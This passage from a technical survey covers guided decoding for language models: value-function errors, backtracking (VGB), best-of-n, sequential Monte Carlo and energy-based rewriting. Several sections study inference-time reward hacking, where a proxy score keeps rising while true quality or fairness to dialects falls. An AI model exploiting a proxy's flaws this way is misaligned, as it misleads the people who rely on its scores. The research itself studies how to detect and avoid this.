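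These texts all follow the rule, and each token fits its context. Only how often each token appears has drifted, so a reader could not notice the change from a short answer.

Stronger steering magnifies the effect of the same error. If a signal overrates token *a* by 0.05 points, weighted decoding multiplies the odds of *a* by e^(0.05λ), which is 1.05 at λ = 1 and 1.65 at λ = 10. At λ = 10, *a* appears 62% of the time instead of 50%. In a text of 100 tokens, that excess is about 2.4 standard deviations. At λ = 1, it takes nearly 10,000 tokens for the excess to reach the same number of standard deviations.

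### Why the errors fail to cancel

A small error at every prefix need not build up. Write N(x) for the total by which the decoder divides when it rescales the candidates after prefix x:

$$N(x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\, \hat W(xv), \qquad q(y) = p(y) \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\hat W(y_{1:h})}{N(y_{1:h-1})}$$

The exact value function satisfies N(x) = W(x) because the value of a prefix is the average value of its continuations. If the estimate satisfies the same condition, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, and only the errors at the start and at the finished text remain. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance from the target is then at most √(2 ln(1 + ε)) for text of any length, apart from any sampling error. At ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.31.

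The three-token example violates the condition. Each a leaves an uncancelled factor of 2.1/2.05 ≈ 1.024, and each b leaves one of 2/2.05 ≈ 0.976, so a text becomes more probable with every a it contains. The mismatch between lengths in PARGS has the same cause.

One can satisfy the condition automatically by training a second language model to imitate the target and computing values from the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that such implicit value functions guide the choice of single tokens better than separately trained scorers. However, implicit value functions may be harder to learn.

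### A signal that arrives one token late

Guidance can also drift when the scorer is accurate except that it ignores the newest token. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and every 1 adds a point of reward. At λ = 1, the target makes each token a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. Suppose the scorer gives each prefix the value it had one token earlier. This estimate is always within a factor of 2 of the true value, but it is the same for both candidate tokens, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The decoder still writes 1 only half the time, and the gap from the target grows by 0.12 nats with every token.

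Real scorers may well lag like this, because problems in a word or clause often become clear only once it is complete. The delayed score is useless for choosing the current token, but it shows whether the previous one was a mistake. A decoder could use that information if it could go back.

### Deleting the last few tokens

Botta and colleagues let the decoder go back and rewrite recent tokens. After each token, a trained verifier estimates whether the text has gone wrong. If so, the decoder deletes the last B tokens, rewrites them by choosing the base model's most likely token at each step, and then returns to sampling. It can do this at most Q times per text.

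Botta and colleagues first tested backtracking on strings of nested round and square brackets. The base model was a small transformer trained on such strings, and the verifier was a single linear layer that read its hidden state. Trained on only 792 labelled examples, the verifier identified mistakes with 93% accuracy. Nucleus sampling correctly completed 33% of the prefixes after which the model had previously made a mistake, and backtracking with Q = 4 and B = 6 completed 92%.

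The gain was smaller on 10,000 new prompts with an unusual mix of brackets. With Q = 4 and B = 4, backtracking reduced errors from 462 to 200 under plain sampling, but only from 240 to 179 under nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling's truncation had already prevented many of the mistakes that backtracking would have repaired.

In a more practical test, Botta and colleagues had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for code, write test cases for a short Python function. They measured the share of the 800 requested test cases that were both correct and distinct. The best setting without a verifier reached 66.0%, backtracking reached 71.4%, and a verifier that gave random scores reached 66.3%. The 66.0% figure has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the improvement from backtracking is uncertain. Even a perfect verifier reached only 71.9%, which suggests that the remaining errors came mostly from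 CodeLlama. When backtracking deleted ten tokens at a time instead of four, the result fell to 62.2%, perhaps because the model had more text to rewrite and so more chances to make mistakes.

With this method, users have to choose Q and B by trial and error. Always rewriting with the most likely tokens also moves the output away from the target distribution.

### A random walk through prefixes

VGB, the method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, replaces these settings with a rule for when to delete. It adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 to draw random solutions to counting problems. From the current prefix x, VGB either deletes the last token or appends a new one, and chooses among all these moves in proportion to the following weights:

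$$\text{delete: } \hat W(x), \qquad \text{append } v\text{: } p(v \mid x)\, \hat W(xv)$$

Appending uses the same weights as the ordinary decoder. The only addition is the option to delete, which becomes more likely when a prefix has a higher value than its continuations, as in a dead end.

In one of their tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a sentence without the letter "e", which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 unsteered attempts. Token blocking produced a sentence about someone who wants to buy "two hamburgars", because the model had begun a word whose usual ending was forbidden. For VGB, the value of a prefix without an "e" was a constant raised to the power of the number of tokens still to come. With a constant of 0.5, if half of the next-token probability is on permitted tokens, the append weights add up to the delete weight and VGB deletes half the time. If only 1% is on permitted tokens,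 as might happen after "hamburg", it deletes 98% of the time. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from blocking over a wide range of constants.

Errors in Ŵ affect movement in both directions, so they don't build up. If Ŵ overrates a prefix by 5%, the weights for entering it and for leaving it by deletion both rise by 5%. In the long run, the walk spends time at each finished text in proportion to the base model's probability for that text times its final score. Errors at the prefixes along the way affect only how quickly the walk approaches these proportions.

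Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if Ŵ is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value for every unfinished prefix and the final score is exact, the distribution of finished texts can come as close to the target as one likes, even with ε fixed. The number of steps grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴. A walk of that length may stop at an unfinished text, so one has to repeat it up to about H times. A small change to the walk brings the total number of steps back to around H².

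With exact values, the append weights always add up to the delete weight, so the walk is as likely to delete a token as to add one. It therefore needs H² steps on average to get H tokens from the start. For 1,000 tokens, that is a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary decoding.

In the experiments, VGB stopped as soon as it reached a finished text, a shortcut that the proof does not cover. One test used the bracket task from Botta and colleagues with a trained value function. Each method completed a single difficult prompt 3,000 times, adding 17 tokens each time.

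| Method | Correct | Distinct correct texts | Steps per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Ordinary value-guided decoding | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB raised the share of correct texts from 58% to 93% without reducing variety. Always keeping the best of eight candidate tokens was slightly more accurate but produced the same few texts repeatedly. VGB took 23 times as many steps as ordinary decoding. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, removed most of the extra steps. However, in a test of where the opening brackets fell, VGB with momentum was about as far from the target as ordinary decoding, while VGB without momentum came closer than ordinary decoding on all 12 prompts.

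Backtracking can also save time when the signal is late. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a task in which it is hard to train the scorer to detect a wrong choice until one token later. Once the scorer could detect mistakes at that point, VGB found valid texts faster than ordinary decoding, which had to restart after each failure. The advantage grew with the length of the text.

VGB's benefit depends on the value function's input. On a Python task like the one given to CodeLlama, VGB was more accurate than ordinary decoding when the value function used the average hidden state of all tokens written so far. The advantage disappeared when the value function used only the last token's hidden state.

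Ordinary training also falls short of what the guarantee requires. Value functions are usually trained to minimise their average squared error on texts from the base model, but strong steering favours texts that the base model rarely writes. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which this average error is small but the scorer contains no information about the texts that make up much of the target, so no method that relies on it could find them. If the error is instead small on average over texts from the target, they prove the weaker result that VGB gives most of those texts a probability that is too low by at most a factor proportional to H.

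A program can easily compute an exact final score for tasks like balancing brackets, writing code or avoiding a letter, because it can check the finished text. For a goal like helpfulness, the final score comes from a reward model, and VGB would reproduce that model's mistakes.

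## When does a higher score stop meaning better text?

A decoder can follow its reward model perfectly and still produce worse text, because a reward model only approximates what people want. Researchers call the score a method optimizes the proxy reward, and the quality people want the true reward. For a toxicity filter, the proxy is a classifier's output, and the true reward is whether readers would find the text acceptable. Nobody can measure the true reward for every text, so studies use substitutes such as ratings from a few people, scores from a larger model or, for exam questions, the correct answer.

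### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the winner's curse, an idea from economics, to generated text. When several bidders estimate what an item is worth, the winner is usually someone who overestimated it. Likewise, the candidate text with the highest proxy reward is probably good, but its score is probably also too high.

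Suppose each text's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of a high score is then error. The top-scoring text out of 10 has an average score of 2.2 and an average true quality of 1.1. Choosing from 1,000 texts instead raises these averages to 4.6 and 2.3, so the true quality and the overestimate both roughly double.

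The winner's curse can make scores misleading without making the text worse. Quality falls when the texts at the top of the ranking are worse than those a little further down. For example, a reward model may have learned that confident answers tend to be better. That may be true of most answers, but the highest scores could go to answers that are confident about things nobody knows.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially with λ, which rises as the KL penalty weakens. If a text's reward is one point too high, the tilted distribution makes it e^λ times as likely as it should be, relative to other texts. The paper uses the same analysis to justify combining several reward models. Averaging their scores reduces the errors that differ between models but keeps the ones they share.

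### One peak or several?

Khalaf and colleagues consider any method with a strength setting, such as λ in the tilted distribution or n in best-of-n, that raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model. They define inference-time reward hacking as the case where the average true reward is lower beyond some setting, called the hacking threshold, than at that threshold, although the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising.

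Their toy example replaces each text's score with its rank u among the base model's texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A text with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the base model writes. The true reward is

$$t(u) = \frac{u^{12}(1-u)}{C}$$

where C scales the maximum to 1. True quality rises with rank up to u = 12/13 ≈ 0.92, then drops to zero at the very top. With the rank as the reward, the tilted distribution gives these averages:

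| λ | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 13.5 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 2.91 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.15 | 4.30 |

The true reward peaks near λ = 13.5. At λ = 200 the proxy reward is almost perfect, but the text is worse than with no steering.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction as the strength rises or has exactly one turning point. The main condition is that, for any two texts, the ratio of the higher-scoring text's probability to the other's keeps growing as the strength rises. Best-of-n and the tilted distribution both meet this condition. The true reward must also have an upper and a lower limit, as ratings do.

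The true reward can then follow one of four patterns. It may improve throughout, decline from the start, rise and then fall, which is reward hacking, or fall and then rise, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. In their analysis, the pattern depends on whether quality rises or falls with the proxy score at the bottom and at the top of the ranking. In the toy example, quality rises with the score at the bottom and falls with it at the top.

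As stated, though, the theorem seems too strong. Suppose the lowest-scoring 90% of texts are bad, the next 9.9% are good, the next 0.099% are bad and the top 0.001% are good. Best-of-n then returns a good text about 10% of the time at n = 1, 95% at n = 50, 10% again at n = 10,000, and nearly always at n = 1,000,000. The chance of a good text therefore has two turning points, even though best-of-n meets the theorem's conditions. A single peak does follow if true quality rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, as in the toy example. Real reward models may often behave like that, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

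### Finding the turning point

For the tilted distribution, a short formula describes when stronger steering helps. A small increase in λ raises or lowers each text's probability according to how far its reward r is above or below the average. The average true reward t therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_q[t] = \mathrm{Cov}_q(t, r)$$

The covariance on the right is positive when texts with higher proxy rewards tend to be better. At the turning point it is zero, so the score no longer predicts quality among the texts the steered model writes. A good correlation on ordinary text therefore shows only that a small amount of steering will help.

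HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the strength at which this rate of change is zero. It takes texts from the base model that have both a proxy and a true score, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and reweights the texts to estimate how the average true reward would change at each strength. A standard root-finding routine then locates the zero. The calibration happens once and doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

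Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, written by a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. They altered the proxy so that, among the top-scoring summaries only, better ones received lower scores. They then compared ordinary best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random with probabilities proportional to e^(λr). Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

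In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, which stood in for the true reward. They added noise to 25% of the labels in half of the training sets. Some of the resulting proxies led to reward hacking, and in those cases a tuned setting reached the peak without the later decline. The scores of other proxies diverged from AlpacaRM's from the start, so the best choice was λ = 0. In a later presentation, they report that tuning also reduced hacking on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of hard exam questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. Exam questions make a cleaner test because the true reward is whether the answer is correct.

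HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. HedgeTune then finds where that judge's ratings peak, so it cannot detect mistakes the judge shares with the proxy.

### From whole texts to single tokens

Khalaf and colleagues study best-of-n, its variants and the tilted distribution, all of which choose among whole texts. Token-by-token steering gives no such guarantee. When λ rises slightly in weighted decoding, the log-probability of a text y changes at the rate

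$$\frac{d}{d\lambda} \log q(y) = \sum_t \bigl(s(y_t) - \bar s_t\bigr)$$

where s(y_t) is the signal for the token at step t and s̄_t is the average signal over the candidates at that step, weighted by their steered probabilities. A text becomes more likely if its tokens score better than the alternatives along the way, whatever the reward of the finished text.

In the A/B example, suppose an acceptable text earns a reward of 1.1 if it begins with A and 1 if it begins with B, and all other texts earn 0. The base model writes acceptable A texts 0.11 times as often as acceptable B texts. At λ = 10, the tilted distribution raises this ratio to 0.30, because the A texts have the higher reward. A decoder that steers by average reward lowers it to 0.0004, because most texts that begin with A are unacceptable. Stronger steering with this decoder makes the highest-scoring texts rarer, which violates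 the theorem's main condition.

Applying the result to a token-level decoder means assuming that a higher λ consistently shifts probability towards finished texts with higher proxy rewards, and that quality has a single peak along the proxy ranking. HedgeTune's reweighting also needs the first assumption, because without it a text's proxy score doesn't determine how its probability changes with λ. The alternative is to generate new text at several weights and have someone rate it, as Kim and colleagues did for SyRuP. The steep fall in ratings at high reward weights looks like reward hacking, but a test of six weights can easily miss a second peak.

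*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a token score that fails when a decoder relies on it too heavily. The method compares a model before and after DPO and picks the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. These factors may be unreliable for unlikely tokens because DPO uses fairly small datasets. If DPO raises one token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its factor is 100, while a sensible token that goes from 30% to 60% has a factor of only 2. According to the paper, a decoder that maximises this score without limits typically produces degenerate text. The method therefore chooses only among tokens to which the DPO-trained model gives a high enough probability.

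Most other recent evidence concerns whole answers or media other than text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the gap between proxy and true reward grows under strong optimisation, both in fine-tuning and in choosing among finished answers. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) steers image generators at every step with the difference between a small model before and after alignment training. Every quality measure rose to a broad peak at moderate steering strength and then declined.

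### Fluent text with something missing

A proxy's mistakes can also do harm without making the text less fluent. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic: removing toxic documents from its training data, steering it with PPLM, and filtering its output by drawing up to four continuations until a classifier rated one as safe. For harmless prompts, the probability that Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic fell from 44% to 25% with PPLM and to 5% with the output filter. Combining all three methods lowered it to 1%.

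Human annotators agreed that the text had become less toxic overall. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, they found far fewer toxic ones than expected from the scores, and the gap widened as the interventions became stronger. After strong interventions, most of the texts that Perspective flagged as likely toxic were false alarms.

As steering makes toxic text rarer, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are harmless, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of all texts are toxic, 83% of the texts it flags are toxic. If steering reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, only 8% of the texts it flags are toxic.

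Many of the false alarms involved words for minority groups. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Pushing the score lower would remove more such text, whether or not it was harmful. This problem did not show up in the quality ratings, where the detoxified models were within 4% of the original for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt.

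Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured the effect of detoxification on minority language. They detoxified GPT-2 Medium separately with PPLM, GeDi, fine-tuning on non-toxic text and an output filter. For every method except the filter, they then computed the model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts text, on harmless tweets written by people. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in White-Aligned English, the paper's term for the majority dialect, but by 4.3 for tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

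The gap grew with the steering weight, λ. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high for tweets in African-American English as for equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised λ in GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. A model steered that strongly would hardly ever write a sentence in African-American English. At GeDi's usual weight of 30, the perplexities were nearly infinite, so they used λ = 0.3 when comparing GeDi with other methods.

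They also had the models continue the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and asked crowdworkers to compare the results with those of unsteered GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity but also lowered quality, more so for African-American English. The steered models often changed the subject, and GeDi continued one tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". GeDi's good ratings from Krause and colleagues' readers may therefore not carry over to other prompts and decoding methods.

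Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. If "gay" is five times as common in comments labelled toxic as in the rest, an expert and an anti-expert that have learned this difference will divide the word's odds by 5 at λ = 1 and by 25 at λ = 2, even in a harmless sentence about a wedding.

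Welbl and colleagues found similar harm to coverage, but they measured it mainly on models with filtered training data, not on steered ones. Those models became worse at predicting text about women than text about men, and worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than in White-Aligned English. For output filters, they proved that such measurements can miss severe bias. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the average loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

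$$\frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If a filter rejected 99% of texts that mention a woman and accepted everything else, the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046 nats per token, which is less than 5% in perplexity. The average would therefore barely change, even though nearly all texts that mention women would be gone.

Dialect also affects the scores of newer reward models, though not always in the same direction. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found moderate to strong bias against African-American English in the models it tested. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that most reward models score a text differently when only its dialect changes, but every model scored one dialect higher on some tasks and the other higher on others. Words that occur only in the dialect versions received higher scores, on average, than words that occur only in standard English. This makes it hard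 to use a reward model's scores for whole answers to predict how it will treat a dialect when it steers single tokens.

### Graders that share the same mistakes

When the same classifier steers and grades a text, the errors that the steering exploited also inflate the grade. Grading with a second classifier helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of three independent parts: the true quality, an error shared by all classifiers trained on similar data, and an error of its own. If each part is normally distributed with variance 1, the tilted distribution at λ = 1 raises the average of each by 1 point. The score from the steering classifier then rises by 3 points and the score from a second classifier with similar training rises by 2, although the true quality has improved by only 1.

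Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a separate classifier, so Perspective did not score text that it had also been used to select. However, both classifiers were trained on labelled online comments and may share biases about words like "gay". The problem is worse for PPO and Quark, because Perspective provided both their training reward and their final toxicity scores. Those low scores may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. DExperts and RAD used their own scorers, but these were also trained on rated online comments.

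A more independent judge can give a considerably different result. With FastGuide, for example, the reward model's score rose clearly, but a separate judge model's rating hardly changed. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar disagreement about dialect when they prompted the model with the strictest training filter with tweets. Perspective classified continuations as toxic for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in White-Aligned English, but human annotators, who read 100 samples for each dialect, found no such gap.

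Human judgement is also an imperfect measure of true reward. The annotators' agreement with one another about toxicity was 0.49, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The usual toxicity test makes toxicity harder to judge because it stops after 20 tokens, which gives raters little context and can cut a harmless word down to "ass". The annotators and Perspective agreed more often on longer continuations.

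## Do re-ranking, resampling or further training avoid the problem?

Best-of-n doesn't change the next-token probabilities. The base model writes n complete answers and a reward model picks one. The reward model can still pick a bad answer, but only if the base model wrote one, which limits how often this happens. If one answer in 10,000 is garbled, only about 0.6% of sets of 64 answers contain a garbled one, so best-of-64 can't return garbled text more often than that, even if the reward model gives it the highest scores. Weighted decoding has no comparable limit, because a large enough λ can make almost any token nearly certain.

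The KL divergence has a limit for the same reason. Rank the base model's answers by reward, with u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The winner ranks below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by the derivative, nu^(n−1), and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\bigl(n u^{n-1}\bigr)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

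Mudgal and colleagues use this formula as an upper bound, since ties between answers can only lower the divergence. The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Token-level steering adds divergence at every step. If each of 100 steps added 0.15 nats, as in the soup example at λ = 2, the total would be 15 nats. Best-of-n would need about 9 million answers to reach that divergence.

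Best-of-n also gets close to the highest average reward possible for its divergence. If the reward is an answer's rank, scaled from 0 to 1, best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.80 and a divergence of 0.64 nats. The tilted distribution, which has the smallest possible divergence for a given average reward, needs 0.62 nats to reach the same average.

The drawback of best-of-n is weak control, since it can make a rare attribute at most n times as common. If 1% of the base model's answers have the attribute, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including at least one such answer, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 attempts. If one answer in 10,000 has it, reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 attempts.

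Token-level steering can succeed here because it makes suitable tokens more likely at each step, instead of relying on chance to produce a whole suitable text. Suppose a text has the attribute only if all 20 of its tokens are suitable, and the base model picks a suitable token 63% of the time. About one text in 10,000 will have the attribute. If steering multiplies the odds of a suitable token by 20 at every step, the chance rises to 97% per token and 56% for the whole text.

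Text that reads naturally can also be wrong. When Lin and Zhang tested best-of-n on MMLU-Pro with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising n from 2 to 48 first increased accuracy and then lowered it, while the reward kept rising.

### Choosing a block at a time

Blockwise controlled decoding applies the same kind of selection to short pieces of text. The base model writes n continuations of M tokens each, a prefix scorer rates them, and the highest-rated one is added to the answer. The process then repeats from the longer prefix.

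Suppose an answer has 128 tokens and the method chooses among four blocks of 32 tokens at each of four stages. The base model writes 512 tokens, as many as in best-of-4. But the method makes four selections instead of one, so the bound on the divergence is four times as large, at 2.55 nats. The extra divergence allows stronger control for the same amount of generated text, and the base model still writes every block.

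In the tests by Mudgal and colleagues, blockwise selection needed up to ten times fewer candidates than best-of-n to reach the same reward. It can also show the user each block as soon as it is chosen, whereas best-of-n has to finish all its answers first. But it depends on scores for unfinished text, which may be inaccurate.

Mudgal and colleagues compared the average reward that different methods achieved at a given KL divergence, up to 10 nats. Best-of-n and blockwise selection did consistently better than token-level steering and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The comparison measured divergence over whole texts, which should have favoured reinforcement learning because its training penalises that same divergence.

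In a test of safe dialogue, best-of-n seems to have had a better trade-off than blockwise selection. However, it made the conversations about three times as long, even though the reward concerned only safety, while blockwise selection hardly changed their length.

Token-level steering did worse when safety was measured with a second reward model. At λ = 0.1, the average safety score rose by 7% on the reward model used to train the prefix scorer but fell by 5% on the separate model. At λ = 2, the score on the separate model fell by 27%. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to over-optimisation. They did not publish this check for blockwise selection, which uses the same scorer and might have the same problem.

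### Keeping many drafts at once

Blockwise selection keeps one partial text and discards the rest for good. Sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that statisticians developed for tracking moving objects and similar problems, keeps a whole set of partial texts and lets them compete:

1. The base model extends every partial text by one token or one block.
2. A reward function scores each extended text, and the method multiplies the text's weight by the result.
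3. If a few texts hold most of the weight, the method draws a new set of the same size from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Promising texts are likely to appear several times in the new set, and poor ones tend to drop out. All weights are then equal again.
4. The cycle repeats until the texts are complete.

The usual test in step 3 is the effective sample size. If the weights are rescaled to sum to one, it equals one divided by the sum of their squares. For 16 texts, it is 16 when all the weights are equal and 4 when four texts share all the weight equally.

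Resampling corrects the proportions of A and B in the earlier example. Of 1,000 partial texts, about 500 begin with A and 500 with B. After the second token, about 50 of the A texts and 450 of the B texts are acceptable, and the others get a weight of zero. A new set drawn from the 500 acceptable texts has A 10% of the time, as in the target distribution, whereas blocking bad tokens gave A 50% of the time.

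With only 16 drafts, the method is less reliable. If the scores are misleading early on, resampling may eliminate every draft that would have turned out well, and the survivors may all be copies of one text. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. When resampling duplicates a low-scoring draft, the base model writes an alternative to its last block. It then continues each version twice, and the method uses the results, rather than a trained scorer, to estimate how well each version is likely to turn out. The better the new version looks in comparison, the more likely it is to replace the old one.

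They tested the method on three models with 7 billion parameters, using 16 drafts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 (mathematics), HumanEval (short Python functions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, here applied to mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Base | Best-of-n | Monte Carlo, no repair | Monte Carlo, with repair | GRPO |
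|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 60.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 28.2 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 34.3 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
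| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 43.3 | 62.8 | 78.1 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPQA | 33.3 | 33.8 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 33.3 |

The repair step raised scores on every test, by 2.6 to 15.3 percentage points. The comparison with best-of-n is less informative, because best-of-n chose the answer with the highest probability under the base model, without using the reward. The code results may also overstate the method's benefit. Unit tests supplied the reward for code and also graded the final answers, so any overlap between the two sets of tests would let the method search for an answer that passes. Part of the gain over the base model comes from the lower temperature that the method uses for its drafts. On GPQA, lowering the temperature alone took DeepSeek-Math-7B to 43.0%, slightly above the full method's score.

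The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. On 82 of the HumanEval problems, its accuracy rose to 94% when it could generate about 144,000 tokens per problem, while best-of-n and Monte Carlo without repair stopped improving at 73%. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues measured correctness but not fluency, so it is unknown whether the method would make an essay or a conversation read less naturally.

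### Rewriting from a random point

An ordinary reward model scores complete answers more reliably than fragments. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, therefore keep the answer complete at every stage. Their method, energy-based decoding, starts with four answers from the base model and takes the one with the highest reward. It then picks a random point in the answer, keeps everything before it, and has the base model write a new ending. The new version replaces the old one with probability

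$$\min\Bigl(1,\; e^{\lambda\,[\,r(y_{\text{new}}) - r(y_{\text{old}})\,]}\Bigr)$$

A better answer always replaces the old one, and a worse one sometimes does, which helps the process escape an answer that no single change would improve. Wang and colleagues set λ to 3.5 and measure reward in units of the standard deviation of the first four answers' rewards, so a new version that scores half a standard deviation lower has a 17% chance of being accepted.

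The formula leaves out the base model's probabilities because the base model wrote the new ending, so likely endings already come up more often. If the process ran forever, it would sample from the tilted distribution, as long as the choice of cutting point did not depend on the answer. In the method as described, the choice does depend on the answer's length, because the possible cutting points divide the current answer into 12 equal blocks. This probably matters little, since the process stops after 12 rewrites, long before it could settle into any exact distribution.

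Wang and colleagues tested energy-based decoding on question answering with models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Such models tend to continue a question as if it were part of a web page. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, the method raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.8 to 44.5 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 8.6 to 21.0. Llama-3-8B improved only from 1.5 to 3.9, perhaps because it rarely writes a proper answer for the reward model to select.

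The scores for open-ended writing are the closest thing to a fluency measure here, and they rose for all five models. Qwen2.5-7B's score, for example, rose from 3.2 to 4.3. Power sampling, a competing method, uses no reward and favours text to which the base model already assigns high probability. It lowered every model's writing score, to 1.9 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Energy-based decoding took 8 to 22 times as long as ordinary decoding on exam questions and 20 to 35 times as long on open-ended tasks. The main comparison leaves out best-of-16, which would generate the same total number of answers, so it is unclear how much the rewriting improves on simply picking the best of 16 answers.

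### Revising a draft with gradients

All these methods rely on the base model producing good text by chance. Gradients can instead indicate which words to change, as in Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing (DAB), described earlier, which rewrites a draft towards bias tokens.

Pynadath and Zhang compared DAB with three other gradient methods, MuCOLA, COLD and BOLT, and with LM-Steer, which learns a fixed change to the model's word embeddings. MuCOLA and COLD adjust lists of numbers that stand for the words, then convert them to words. BOLT adds adjustable numbers to the logits while the base model writes. Sentiment was measured as the average probability of positive sentiment according to a classifier that did not guide the text, and toxicity as the highest score for each opening, averaged over all openings.

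| Method | Positive sentiment | Perplexity | Toxicity | Perplexity | Keyword included | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCOLA | 0.84 | 34.8 | 0.27 | 58.0 | 100% | 475.3 |
| COLD | 0.52 | 15.9 | 0.27 | 38.9 | 100% | 242.0 |
| BOLT | 0.75 | 9.9 | 0.26 | 27.3 | 99.1% | 32.0 |
| LM-Steer | 0.90 | 72.2 | 0.27 | 52.7 | – | – |
| DAB | 0.89 | 11.8 | 0.21 | 25.6 | 99.0% | 23.4 |

DAB combined strong control with low perplexity on all three tasks. The differences were largest in the keyword test. MuCOLA and COLD always included the keyword, but a grammar classifier gave their text average scores of 0.25 and 0.21, compared with 0.73 for DAB. Pynadath and Zhang attribute DAB's advantage to working with actual words throughout. Small changes to a list of numbers often don't change the chosen word, whereas DAB can replace many words at once. BOLT's perplexity rose as it made more revisions,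 while DAB's stayed stable.

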